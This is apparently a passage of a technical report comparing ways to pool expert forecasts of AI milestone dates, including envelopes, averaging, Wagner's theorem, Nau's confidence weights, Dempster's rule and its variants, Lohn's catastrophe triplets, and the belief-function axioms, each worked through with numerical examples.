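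Theorists also disagree about which distributions belong in the pooled credal set. They usually add all mixtures of the experts' distributions, which makes the set convex. This leaves the bounds on single events unchanged but can change decisions. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) gives an example in which two people assign three possible states the probabilities (1/8, 3/4, 1/8) and (3/4, 1/8, 1/8). A compromise action has an expected payoff of 3.56 for one person, who can get 4.38 from another action, and 2.94 for the other, who can get 3.13, so neither would choose it. Yet it is the best action under an even mixture of their probabilities. Someone who treats the mixture as admissible may therefore choose an action that both experts reject. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts this, because he regards every mixture as a permissible way to resolve the disagreement.

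The envelope is the same whether the analyst pools the forecasts before or after updating on news. Suppose one expert gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to arrival by 2030, in 2031–2034, and later or never, while another gives 0, 0.1 and 0.9. If 2030 passes without the milestone, the experts' probabilities of arrival by 2034 become 0.5 and 0.1, and the envelope runs from 0.1 to 0.5 in either order. An equal-weight average is 0.30 if the experts update first and 0.17 if the analyst pools first. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, prove that convex pooling has this order-independence for ordinary Bayesian updating and for some other kinds. They argue that no method returning a single distribution is as versatile.

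### The intersection

The intersection rule assumes that every expert's bounds are right. Ana's bounds require a probability of at least 0.8 for arrival by 2034, and Chloe's allow at most 0.2, so nothing remains. Miranda, Troffaes and Destercke (2014), in *A Geometric and Game-Theoretic Study of the Conjunction of Possibility Measures*, give a test for two experts, which earlier authors proved both for possibility measures (a class that includes simple support functions) and for belief functions. The experts are compatible exactly when, for every event A,

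Pl₁(A) + Pl₂(not A) ≥ 1

If A is arrival by 2034, Chloe gives A a plausibility of 0.2, and Ana gives its complement a plausibility of 0.2. The sum is 0.4, so the experts fail the test.

This failure is called sure loss. Under the betting interpretation, Ana's bounds commit her to paying up to 0.8 for a ticket that pays 1 if the milestone arrives by 2034, and Chloe's commit her to paying up to 0.8 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. Someone who adopted both sets of bounds would pay 1.6 for the two tickets and collect exactly 1, losing 0.6 whether or not the milestone arrives by then.

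Intersection can be very informative when the experts' ranges overlap. Ana and Ben each allow a probability of at most 0.2 outside their own range, so any distribution that satisfies both forecasts puts at least 0.6 on 2030–2034, the years their ranges share. Neither expert alone gives those years any belief. The analyst therefore has to recalculate the bounds by linear programming over the distributions that satisfy both forecasts, because taking the highest belief and the lowest plausibility for each event would miss the 0.6 lower bound.

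The result of intersection depends heavily on who is on the panel. Intersecting Ana's and Ben's forecasts gives a probability of at least 0.8 for arrival by 2034, while intersecting Ben's and Chloe's gives at most 0.2. Each new expert can shrink the set of surviving distributions but never enlarge it, and Nau complains that the set comes to reflect the most extreme opinions when a large panel ought to settle near an average one. All methods for repairing an empty intersection require the analyst to weaken at least one expert's forecast.

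### The average

With equal weights, the pooled masses are 0.27 on each of the three ranges and 0.2 on the frame. Only Ana's range lies inside the event "by the end of 2034", so its belief is 0.27. Only Chloe's lies wholly outside, so its plausibility is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. In general, with non-negative weights wᵢ that sum to one:

m(A) = Σ wᵢ mᵢ(A), and therefore Bel(A) = Σ wᵢ Belᵢ(A) and Pl(A) = Σ wᵢ Plᵢ(A)

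Averages of non-negative masses are non-negative and still sum to one. The result is therefore always a belief function, however badly the experts conflict.

*Constructing Lower Probabilities* (Wagner and Tonn, 2013) gives a model where the average is exactly right. In this model, exactly one of several sources applies, the analyst knows the probability of each, and each source has its own lower bounds. The lower envelope of all distributions that fit this description is the average of the bounds, weighted by those probabilities. The paper's more general formula reduces to the plain envelope when the analyst knows nothing about which source applies, and it also covers cases in between. For example, if the analyst will say only that Ana, Ben and Chloe each have at least a 20% chance of being the one to follow, the bounds for arrival by 2034 are 0.16 and 0.84.

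*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) illustrates the same assumption with a claim about "Cambridge" that has a probability of 0.3 if the speaker means the city in England and 0.8 if they mean the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the correct probability is 0.55. A planner is in the same position when a law will use one of two definitions of AGI and the planner doesn't know which. The assumption less clearly fits three experts forecasting under one definition, because all three forecasts may be wrong.

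Averaging limits an outlier's influence. On the panel of 99 experts like Ana and one like Chloe, the bounds for arrival by 2034 are 0.79 and 0.99. Replacing one of n experts moves either bound by at most 1/n. As the panel grows, the bounds settle near its average opinion, but the gap between them always equals the average of the experts' own gaps, so it doesn't close just because the experts agree or the panel is large.

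### Wagner's theorem

The best-known formal argument for averaging belief functions comes from Carl Wagner, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee. Wagner (1988), in *Consensus for Belief Functions and Related Uncertainty Measures*, looks for a rule that turns any list of belief functions into one pooled belief function, subject to two kinds of axiom:

- **Event by event.** The pooled belief in an event depends only on the beliefs that the experts give to that same event. The formula may differ from one event to another.
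- **Unanimity at c.** If every expert gives an event a belief of c, so does the pooled belief function. Wagner needs this only for c = 1 and c = 1/2.

On a frame with at least three outcomes, weighted averages are the only rules that satisfy these axioms. If the experts all supply ordinary probability distributions, the result requires at least four outcomes.

The proof first shows that the event-by-event axiom and unanimity at 1 force one formula, F, to serve for every event. Now take three periods, early, middle and late. Let each expert put mass x on early, y on middle, 1/2 − x on {early, late} and 1/2 − y on {middle, late}, where x and y are at most 1/2 and may differ between experts. Every expert's belief in {early, late} is then 1/2, and so is every expert's belief in {middle, late}. By unanimity, the pooled beliefs in these two events are 1/2 as well. Converting the pooled beliefs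 back into masses gives

m({early, middle}) = F(x + y) − F(x) − F(y)

m(frame) = F(x) + F(y) − F(x + y)

These two masses are the same quantity with opposite signs. Since neither can be negative, both are zero, so F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y). Together with unanimity at 1, this makes F a weighted average.

The theorem does not supply the weights, and even giving Ana a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 satisfies every axiom. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions with two outcomes, such as catastrophe or no catastrophe, where taking the lowest belief satisfies the axioms too. For ordinary probabilities on three outcomes, taking the lower of two experts' numbers also satisfies them.

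The journal version, *Consensus for belief functions and related uncertainty measures* (Wagner, 1989), adds that the results still hold if the pooled function only has to meet a weaker form of the condition that defines belief functions. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) derives averaging of ordinary probabilities from similar conditions for any set of questions that isn't nested. Questions are nested when each event implies the next, so the result doesn't cover a survey that asks only for the chance that a milestone arrives by 2030, by 2040 and by 2050.

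### How far the axioms convince

Unanimity at 1 is hard to dispute if the analyst has already discounted the experts for unreliability, but unanimity at 1/2 is more doubtful. Suppose Ana and a colleague each have a separate piece of evidence that supports arrival by 2034 to degree 0.5. Under the axiom, the combined support must also be 0.5, but it should arguably be higher if the two pieces really are independent. Dempster's rule, which assumes independence, as Cattaneo notes in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, gives 0.75.

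Tammet and colleagues measure the same defect with ordinary probabilities. Two sources start from even odds, see conditionally independent evidence, and each correctly report a probability of 0.8. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would say 0.94, but the average stays at 0.8, even with a hundred such reports. This is a serious fault when panel members have separate evidence, but AI forecasters probably share much of theirs, since they read many of the same papers and watch the same benchmarks. If two experts repeat one body of evidence, 0.8 is the right answer, and multiplying their odds would count the evidence twice. Most panels presumably fall between these extremes, so the average will be too cautious when their members agree, by an amount that nobody has measured for AI milestones.

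Kyburg and Pittarelli argue against pooling one event at a time. In their example, a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. One gives New Jersey a probability of 0.85 and the other gives it 0.9. He also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and the second professor is certain that he is. That professor deserves no weight, but this is apparent only from the complete forecasts. Similarly, a respondent to an AI survey might give a sensible answer for 2034 but also report that the milestone was reached in 1990. The analyst can remove such respondents before pooling, but if she sets weights by reading everyone's full answers, she has already given up the event-by-event axiom.

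The axiom does prevent the pooled belief in arrival by 2034 from changing when someone divides the years after 2034 into finer periods. This is useful in practice because the periods are mostly the analyst's choice.

But under the axiom, the pooled belief also doesn't depend on why an expert gives an event no belief. Ben gives arrival by 2034 a belief of 0 because his range doesn't settle whether it will happen by then, and Chloe gives it 0 because her range points to a later arrival. Averaging either one with Ana's 0.8 produces 0.4. Only the plausibility differs, at 1 with Ben and 0.6 with Chloe. It seems wrong that Ben should halve Ana's support when he has no evidence on the question. An expert who puts all mass on the frame has the same effect on every event short of the frame, whereas under the intersection rule such an expert changes nothing.

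Wagner's theorem also requires the pooled result to always be a belief function, a condition that isn't among his numbered axioms. The envelope satisfies the event-by-event axiom on any frame and unanimity for every value of c. It fails only this condition, because its masses can be negative. The theorem therefore gives no reason to average if an analyst is content to report a lower envelope. This condition seems the weakest point in the argument, since it is a mathematical convenience and not a fact about experts.

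Wagner himself has reservations. An average of ordinary probability distributions is an ordinary probability distribution, so his axioms prevent the analyst from responding to disagreement with a wider interval. He calls a rule that could do so an attractive possibility. Dropping unanimity at 1/2 allows such a rule, but his only example is crude because it gives an event a belief of 1 if a chosen expert is certain of it and 0 otherwise. He was also studying weaker axioms that would let the pooled belief in an event depend on the experts' beliefs in related events.

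An average therefore can't distinguish the two panels described at the start of the report. The envelope can, because it gives 0.1 to 0.9 for the divided pair and exactly 0.5 for the pair with no evidence. Averaging Ana's and Chloe's forecasts, without Ben's, gives a probability of 0.4 to 0.6 for arrival by 2034, an interval no wider than either expert's own, although the two experts contradict each other. Anyone who publishes an average should also publish the envelope, or at least the individual forecasts.

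Averaging can also make two milestones dependent when the experts all consider them independent. Suppose one expert gives each milestone a 10% chance, and hence 1% to both arriving, while another gives 50% to each and 25% to both. The averages are 30% for each milestone and 13% for both, but independence would require 9% for both. Kyburg and Pittarelli, who use these numbers for coin tosses, count this against averaging when the experts seriously believe in the independence. A reasonable reply is that if the analyst doesn't know which expert is right, the arrival of one milestone is evidence that the more optimistic expert is, and should raise the probability of the other milestone.

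### Nau's confidence weights

Nau wanted a rule between the union of the experts' credal sets, which can only grow as experts are added, and their intersection, which can only shrink. Neither lets the analyst give a better-informed expert more influence. He also considered averaging the lower and upper probabilities directly, but thought the reasons for doing so were unclear. He instead asks each expert how much they would bet on their bounds.

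Each expert has a limited stake. A lower bound p with a confidence weight c means the expert will risk at most a share c of that stake betting on the event at price p. Experts may give several bounds, with more confidence in the looser ones. A single opponent bets against all the experts at once. Because stakes are limited, she bets with every expert whose bounds she finds favourable, so all of those experts influence the outcome. If stakes were unlimited, she would bet only with whoever offered her the best price, and the result would be the intersection.

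To pool the experts, the analyst scores every possible probability x. An expert's score is 1 when x lies within their bounds. With one lower bound p and one upper bound q, both held with confidence c, it falls in a straight line outside them:

z = 1 − c(1 − x/p), for x below p

z = 1 − c(x − q)/(1 − q), for x above q

The panel's score is the average of these scores, weighted by each expert's stake. The values of x with the highest panel score form the pooled interval, and 1 minus that score measures how far the experts contradict each other.

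Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have equal stakes and full confidence in their bounds for arrival by 2034. For any x between 0.2 and 0.8, Ana scores 1.25x, Chloe scores 1.25(1 − x) and Ben scores 1. The panel's score is 0.75 throughout that range and lower outside it. The pooled interval is therefore 0.2 to 0.8, with an incoherence of 25%. It is narrower than the envelope and wider than the average, while the intersection is empty.

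The result is also sensitive to the experts' confidence. If Chloe's confidence drops from 1 to 0.5, the interval shrinks to the single value 0.8, which is Ana's bound. Additional bounds make the result less sensitive. If Ana says "at least 0.8" with confidence 0.5 and "at least 0.5" with confidence 1, and Chloe says "at most 0.2" with confidence 0.5 and "at most 0.5" with confidence 1, the pooled interval is about 0.36 to 0.64 and the incoherence falls to 12.5%.

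When the experts' intervals overlap, the highest-scoring values are the ones they share, so the pool can be more precise than any single expert's interval. When all the experts give the same bounds, the pool keeps them. Nau proves that his rule preserves unanimity in this way and also respects Bayesian updating, a combination that an earlier impossibility theorem rules out for single probabilities. But like averaging, the rule gives no extra credit for independent agreement.

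He also describes an alternative in which the experts first bet with each other. Two experts start with intervals of 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, and the second can tolerate twice as much financial risk. If neither learns anything from the other, trading brings them to a common value of 0.3652. A later observer can then use the intersection, because trading has removed the contradiction. However, the final number depends on how much the experts need the money as well as on what they believe.

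For AI milestones, the obstacle is getting the confidence weights. Public forecasts such as Hinton's and Amodei's don't come with betting stakes, and a bet on Chloe's range might not pay out until 2080. Nau's weight measures how much an expert would risk on a bound for a probability. The expert has to supply it separately, and an analyst can't substitute the 0.8 from "80% confident", which is the probability that the date falls in a range.

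## Pooling by Dempster's rule and its variants

Unlike averaging, Dempster's rule strengthens belief in a date when experts reach it from separate evidence. It assumes that each forecast rests on its own evidence, which may be sound or worthless, and calculates the pooled belief from every combination of sound and worthless evidence.

### The rule step by step

For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the mass of 0.8 on a range now means a 0.8 chance that the expert's evidence is sound, in which case the milestone arrives within the range. The other 0.2 is the chance that the evidence is worthless, in which case any date remains possible. The analyst proceeds as follows:

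1. Choose one set from each expert, either the range or the whole frame, and find the years that all the chosen sets share.
2. Multiply the masses on the chosen sets.
3. Repeat this for every combination, and add up the products that lead to the same set.
4. Remove the products of combinations that share no years. Their total, K, is the conflict.
5. Divide the remaining products by 1 − K, so that they sum to one again.

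For two experts, the formulas are:

K = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over all B and C with B ∩ C = ∅

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C) / (1 − K), over all B and C with B ∩ C = A

Three experts with two sets each make eight combinations.

| Experts with sound evidence | Years left | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | none | 0.512 | removed |
| Ana and Chloe | none | 0.128 | removed |
| Ana and Ben | 2030–2034 | 0.128 | 0.356 |
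| Ben and Chloe | 2040–2045 | 0.128 | 0.356 |
| Ana only | 2028–2034 | 0.032 | 0.089 |
| Ben only | 2030–2045 | 0.032 | 0.089 |
| Chloe only | 2040–2080 | 0.032 | 0.089 |
| Nobody | whole frame | 0.008 | 0.022 |

The conflict is 0.512 + 0.128 = 0.64, so the analyst divides the other products by 0.36. Arrival by the end of 2034 then has a belief of 0.44, which is the total mass on 2030–2034 and 2028–2034. The total mass on the two sets that start in 2040 is also 0.44, so the plausibility of arrival by the end of 2034 is 0.56.

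Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, justifies the rescaling with an example about spies who send messages in codes drawn at random. If two decoded messages contradict each other, the spies can't have used that pair of codes, so the analyst rules it out and scales up the chances of the other pairs. Here, Ana's and Chloe's evidence can't both be sound. Ruling that out lowers the chance that Ana's is sound from 0.8 to 0.44, and likewise for Chloe's, but leaves Ben's at 0.8. However, the codes really were drawn at random, whereas Ana's 0.8 is a judgement, and a flat contradiction from Chloe may be a reason to rethink that judgement instead of rescaling it.

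The rule has two attractive properties. The result does not depend on the order in which the analyst combines the experts, and an expert who puts all mass on the whole frame does not change it. Combining just Ana and Ben also leaves Ana's 0.8 for arrival by 2034 unchanged, whereas averaging cut it to 0.4.

### Other places to put the conflict

Dempster's rule redistributes the conflicting mass over the nonempty intersections, in proportion to their masses. Most of its variants start from the same products of masses but treat the conflicting mass, here 0.64, differently.

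The unnormalised rule, also called the conjunctive rule, skips step 5 and leaves the 0.64 on the empty set. Arrival by 2034 then has a belief of 0.16 and a plausibility of 0.20. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that Smets recommended this for an "open world", in which the true answer may be missing from the frame. A list of periods that includes "never" leaves out no dates, but mass on the empty set could still be a useful warning that the experts are forecasting different things, which is a real possibility with a term as loose as AGI.

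Yager's rule moves the conflict to the whole frame, so it counts as ignorance. The bounds for arrival by 2034 become 0.16 and 0.84, which seems a fairer description of a panel that contradicts itself. The rule does worse on arrival by 2080, giving it a belief of 0.35 when all three experts, including Ana and Chloe, whose clash causes the conflict, give it 0.8. The result also depends on the order of pooling. If the analyst pools Ana with Chloe, moves their conflict to the frame and only then adds Ben, belief in arrival by 2045 is 0.83, while pooling all three at once gives 0.32. The analyst should therefore combine the whole panel in one step.

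Dubois and Prade's rule moves each conflicting product to the union of the sets that produced it. When the three ranges contradict each other, their 0.512 goes to 2028–2080, because at least one of the experts is presumably right. The 0.128 from the conflict between Ana and Chloe alone still goes to the whole frame, since Ben's set in that combination is the frame. Belief in arrival by 2080 rises to 0.86, and the bounds for 2034 stay at 0.16 and 0.84. On this example the rule is better than Yager's, because it keeps the one point on which all the experts agree.

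The disjunctive rule takes the union of the experts' sets, whether or not they conflict. It suits an analyst who will assume only that at least one source is reliable, the condition given in *Evidence combination for a large number of sources*. The rule never produces conflict, but its bounds are very wide because the pooled belief in an event is the product of the experts' beliefs. The probability of arrival by 2034 is bounded only by 0 and 1. The pooled belief in arrival by 2080 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, and a fourth expert with the same belief of 0.8 would lower it to 0.41.

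### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. His example had two doctors who disagreed about a diagnosis, but the same problem arises with dates. Suppose one expert puts 99% on arrival before 2031 and 1% on 2031–2060, while another puts 99% on arrival after 2060, or never, and 1% on 2031–2060. Their forecasts overlap only in 2031–2060, where the product of their probabilities is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and divides by 0.0001, which gives the middle period a belief of 1, although both experts thought it very unlikely.

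The result doesn't depend on the size of the 1% either. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory of evidence, points out that the shared outcome gets a belief of 1 whatever positive masses the experts put on it, and calls this abnormal. If both experts had put 50% on the middle period, the pooled answer would be the same. In this example, the rival theory's own rule handles the conflict the same way as Dubois and Prade's. It gives 0.98 to the set {before 2031, after 2060 or never}, about 0.01 to each of the two sets that pair the middle period with one of the others, and 0.0001 to the middle period alone.

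Pichon replies that the answer is the only reasonable one if the assumptions hold. The first expert gave no mass to any date after 2060, and the second gave none to any date before 2031. If both are reliable, only the middle period remains possible, however unlikely it seemed beforehand. He adds that a conflict of 0.9999 suggests the assumptions are false, and that the analyst should question them rather than the arithmetic.

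This defends the rule's logic but makes the rule hard to use on forecasts, because experts who write 0% seldom mean that something is impossible. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer for the chance of full automation of labour within ten years was 0%, so roughly half the people asked that question gave it no chance. If these answers are taken literally, a single one makes the pooled forecast rule out full automation within ten years, whatever the other experts said.

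Discounting is the usual remedy. If the analyst gives each expert in Zadeh's example a reliability of 0.99, belief in the middle period falls from 1 to 0.015, and the early and late periods get 0.49 each. This result is sensible, but the rule is very sensitive to the reliability figures, and nobody has accurate enough figures for AI forecasters.

Zadeh also modeled masses as relations in a database, and conjectured from this model that some bodies of evidence can't be combined at all. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, instead models masses as conditional distributions over sets, and argues that the conjecture does not restrict Dempster's rule in that model. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) keeps belief functions but rejects the rule. It argues that the pooled masses are not in general a meaningful combination of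 the originals, and that the theory needs no rule for combining two mass functions on the same frame. An analyst with a panel of forecasters still needs a way to combine their forecasts, but it could be an average or an envelope.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a broader criticism in a 1990 paper. He praised belief functions as a language for describing evidence (Lohn quotes this praise), but he argued that the methods for merging the evidence make poor use of that language and don't produce beliefs fit for rational decisions. He also argued that simpler methods based on likelihoods are serious competitors.

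For example, the intersection of Ana's and Ben's forecasts guarantees a probability of only 0.6 for 2030–2034, but Dempster's rule gives those years a belief of 0.64. The extra 0.04 comes from assuming independence, so a planner who reads 0.64 as a guaranteed minimum is claiming more than the two experts did.

### Whether AI experts are independent

Independence here concerns the evidence behind the forecasts. Two experts can agree completely and still be independent if a flaw in one expert's evidence would not make a flaw in the other's more likely. If Ana and Ben both extrapolate METR's measurements of task length and those measurements are misleading, both forecasts lose their basis. Lohn makes the same point about experts who have read the same articles on AI risk. Forecasters also read each other's forecasts, so a second forecast of 2030 may partly reflect the first.

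The error can be large. If a colleague gives the same forecast as Ana, Dempster's rule raises the belief in 2028–2034 from 0.8 to 0.96, because the forecast fails only if both bodies of evidence are worthless, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Ten such forecasts give more than 0.9999998. On the panel of 99 experts like Ana and one like Chloe, Chloe's dissent has almost no effect, and both bounds for arrival by 2034 are 1 to any reasonable number of decimal places.

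If Ana and her colleague rely on exactly the same evidence, the belief should stay at 0.8. If their two failures have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both occur is 0.12 and the belief should be 0.88. The correlation among AI forecasters is unknown but presumably well above zero, which makes 0.96 too high.

Dempster's rule also distorts quantile forecasts, though less obviously. The medians from the 2023 survey gave masses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 on four successive spans of time. Combining that forecast with an exact copy of itself changes the masses to 0.03, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.03. Without any new evidence, the two cases a cautious planner cares about most, arrival within five years and a wait of more than 50 years, have each dropped in probability from 10% to 3%.

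This example also weakens Pichon's suggestion that analysts use conflict to check the assumptions. The conflict between the two identical forecasts is 0.66, higher than the 0.64 among Ana, Ben and Chloe. When experts spread their mass over several separate periods, most of the products are assigned to the empty set even if the experts agree perfectly. High conflict is therefore a useful warning when each expert names one range, but it is of little use for forecasts given as quantiles.

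*Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) states what a rule for shared evidence must do. Combining two identical mass functions from dependent sources has to return the same mass function. Averaging does this, and so does the cautious rule. The cautious rule first breaks each expert's mass function into simple support functions, one for each set A. The weight w(A) is the mass that the support function for A leaves on the whole frame, so a small weight means strong support. For each set, the pooled weight is the smallest that any expert gives:

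w(A) = min wⱼ(A), over all experts j

The analyst then combines the resulting support functions as usual. Ana and her colleague both have a weight of 0.2 on 2028–2034, so the minimum is 0.2 and the belief stays at 0.8.

This protection is easily lost when experts give ranges of years. If the colleague says 2028–2035 instead, the two experts' weights belong to different sets, and the minimum has no effect. Belief in arrival by 2035 returns to 0.96, although a one-year difference hardly suggests separate evidence. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, who all name different ranges, the cautious rule gives the same masses as the unnormalised rule and so the same conflict of 0.64. An analyst could round all ranges to a few standard periods so that they match more often, but the answer would depend on the rounding. The rule also requires every expert to leave some mass on the whole frame. Quantile forecasts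 leave none, so the analyst has to discount them first.

*Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) sorts the main combination rules by whether the sources are distinct and whether all of them are reliable. The bold rule in its table is the cautious rule's counterpart for unions of sets.

| Evidence | All sources reliable | At least one reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct | Unnormalised (conjunctive) rule | Disjunctive rule |
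| Not distinct | Cautious rule | Bold rule |

Most AI panels lie between the two rows. *Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015) proposes a rule for such cases that is weighted by an estimate of the sources' independence. It becomes the conjunctive rule when the sources are fully independent and the cautious rule when they are fully dependent. For Ana and her colleague, a linear mixture with an independence of 0.25 would give a belief of 0.84. That 0.25 would be hard to estimate from two people who have each answered one question about AGI.

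A cruder method, which may be more practical, is to ask the experts for their main reasons, group those who rely on the same evidence, average within each group, and apply Dempster's rule only between groups. Twenty people who extrapolate the same benchmark would then form one group, while an economist who studies how slowly earlier technologies spread could reasonably count as a separate source.

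Dempster's rule may not suit some evidence, even when that evidence is independent. Denœux (2025), in *Generalised Evidence Theory*, argues that certain evidence is better represented by possibility distributions, which grade how possible each value is, and combined by a rule designed for them. His example is the relative likelihood, which measures how well each value fits the data. Expert ranges are a different kind of input, so his argument does not settle how to pool them.

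### Lohn's two experts

The CSET brief applies these rules to its triplets [C, N, I] of masses on catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. In Lohn's invented example, one expert is 15% confident in catastrophe and the other 20%. He tries three ways of assigning the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Remainder | Triplets | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 0.32 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |
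| All to "no catastrophe" | [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0] | 0.042 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| To "no catastrophe", then 30% reliability | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | 0.078 to 0.58 | 0.076 to 0.59 |

With no evidence against catastrophe, the two forecasts reinforce each other and give a belief of 0.32, higher than either expert's. When the experts assign all the remaining probability to no catastrophe, the conflict is 0.29 and the two rules give different results. Dempster's rule then gives a single probability of 0.042, lower than either expert's, because both forecasts now include strong evidence against catastrophe. At 30% reliability, the conflict is only 0.026 and the choice of rule hardly matters. Belief under Dempster's rule differs by a factor of more than seven between the first two rows, although the experts said "15%" and "20%" in both. The analyst's interpretation of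 the remaining probability can therefore matter more than her choice between these rules.

Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem also gives 0.042, but this holds only if the experts started from even odds. Suppose both began with a 5% chance of catastrophe, and separate evidence moved one to 15% and the other to 20%. Someone who had all of that evidence would put the chance at about 46%. Dempster's rule has no input for the starting point, so it treats any forecast below 50% as evidence against catastrophe, even if the expert's evidence raised it.

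For date forecasts, the hidden starting point depends on how the analyst divides time. Suppose two experts both give 0.5 to arrival before 2040 and 0.5 to later or never. Dempster's rule also gives 0.5 to each. If both experts split "later or never" into two outcomes with 0.25 each, the rule raises the probability of arrival before 2040 to 0.67, although neither expert has changed their forecast for it.

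For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling. The analyst raises each expert's mass on a set to a power, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to one:

m(A) ∝ m₁(A)^w₁ · m₂(A)^w₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

With equal weights, the triplets in the last row of the table give [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. This result lies between the two experts' triplets, and agreement between the experts doesn't strengthen it, which is appropriate if they rely on the same evidence.

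Logarithmic pooling fails on ranges of years because a set keeps mass only if every expert has put mass on exactly that set. The only set to which Ana, Ben and Chloe all assign mass is the whole frame, so pooling moves all the mass there, which represents total ignorance. The same would happen with two experts who said 2028–2034 and 2028–2035. Lohn's two-outcome question avoids the problem because every expert divides mass among the same three sets.

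Two points in the brief need correcting. Lohn says that logarithmic pooling is externally Bayesian and explains this as meaning that the order of combining experts does not matter. The term normally means that pooling forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. Logarithmic pooling of ordinary probabilities has this property, as does the envelope, but averaging does not.

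Lohn's own test compares two routes. One combines experts A and B and then adds C. The other combines A with C and B with C, and then merges the results. With equal weights at every step, C ends up with half the weight on both routes under either averaging or logarithmic pooling, so the test doesn't distinguish the two methods as he says it does. It does distinguish them if C is new evidence that each expert updates on by Bayes' rule, which may be what he had in mind.

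External Bayesianity also fails for triplets with ignorance if the experts update by Dempster's rule. Suppose two experts hold the triplets [0.6, 0.2, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.2, 0.6], and the news is represented by [0.5, 0, 0.5]. Updating first and then pooling gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.68, while pooling first gives 0.66. The difference is small, but an externally Bayesian method would give the same result in either order.

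Converting a triplet to a probability by C/(C + N) leaves out the ignorance altogether. Lohn's second expert, in the version that assigns all the remainder to ignorance, has the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The formula gives 0.2/0.2 = 1, so an expert who admits to knowing very little appears certain of catastrophe. Lohn remarks that ignorance acts like an even prior, but splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 0.6. Discounting an expert doesn't change the result either. An expert with [0.2, 0.8, 0] has a probability of 0.2, and after a discount to 30% reliability the triplet [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] still gives 0.2. The ratio is a meaningful comparison of the evidence for and against a catastrophe, but policymakers should not read it as the chance of one.

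### Five rules on the same forecasts

For arrival by 2034, the four rules that return an answer all centre their intervals on 0.5, because Ana's and Chloe's forecasts for that event are symmetric about 0.5 and Ben's gives no information about it. The intervals differ only in width, which is 1 for the envelope, 0.68 for Yager's rule, 0.47 for the average and 0.11 for Dempster's rule. Dempster's rule gives the narrowest interval even though it removes the disagreement before producing a result, and a planner who saw only "0.44 to 0.56" would not know that two of the three experts contradict each other. An analyst who uses Dempster's rule should report the conflict of 0.64 next to the bounds.

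| Rule | By the end of 2034 | By the end of 2045 | By the end of 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Intersection | no result | no result | no result |
| Average | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.53 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Dempster | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.89 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 |
| Yager | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.32 to 1 | 0.35 to 1 |

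## The axioms, and how to test an aggregate against them

Wagner's theorem covers only pooling rules whose results are always belief functions. If an analyst takes the lower envelope instead, or edits an expert's bounds by hand, the resulting table of lower bounds may not be a belief function. Some tables are worse, because no probability distribution satisfies their bounds. A table is a belief function exactly when it satisfies three axioms, which the analyst can check by calculation.

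### The three axioms

Let L give each event in a finite frame Ω a number from 0 to 1. L is a belief function if and only if it meets these conditions:

- L(∅) = 0
- L(Ω) = 1
- For any number of events A₁, …, Aᵣ, the value of the union is at least the inclusion–exclusion sum:

L(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aᵣ) ≥ Σ (−1)^(|I| − 1) · L(⋂ Aᵢ, i ∈ I), summing over all non-empty selections I of the r events

For two events and for three, the inequality becomes:

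L(A ∪ B) ≥ L(A) + L(B) − L(A ∩ B)

L(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≥ L(A) + L(B) + L(C) − L(A ∩ B) − L(A ∩ C) − L(B ∩ C) + L(A ∩ B ∩ C)

An ordinary probability distribution satisfies both with equality. Wagner and Tonn trace the inequality to a 1953 paper by Gustave Choquet and say that Dempster rediscovered it in 1967 for his own construction.

The two sides differ in the small example that introduced belief and plausibility. The expert's belief was 0.1 for arrival by 2040, 0 for arrival from 2041 to 2060, and 0.7 for arrival by 2060. The last belief exceeds the sum of the first two by 0.6, which is the mass she put on the pair {2031–2040, 2041–2060}. The pair lies inside the union of the two periods but not inside either one.

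Corsato and colleagues use an example to show why the conditions on ∅ and Ω are needed. If L gives every event the same number, say 0.5, the inequality for two events holds with equality. But L then requires the impossible event to have a probability of at least 0.5, which no distribution can satisfy.

### Why the axioms amount to non-negative masses

Suppose first that L comes from a mass function. The left side of the inequality is the total mass on sets inside the union. The right side is the total mass on sets inside at least one of the events, since the alternating signs ensure that each set is counted once. The difference is the mass on sets that fit inside the union but not inside any one event, and it is non-negative because masses are non-negative.

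For the other direction, the analyst needs a way to get from L back to the weights. This is the Möbius inverse:

m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A \ B| · L(B), over all B ⊆ A

Here |A \ B| is the number of outcomes in A but not in B. Summing m over all subsets of an event gives back L for that event, so the conversion loses no information.

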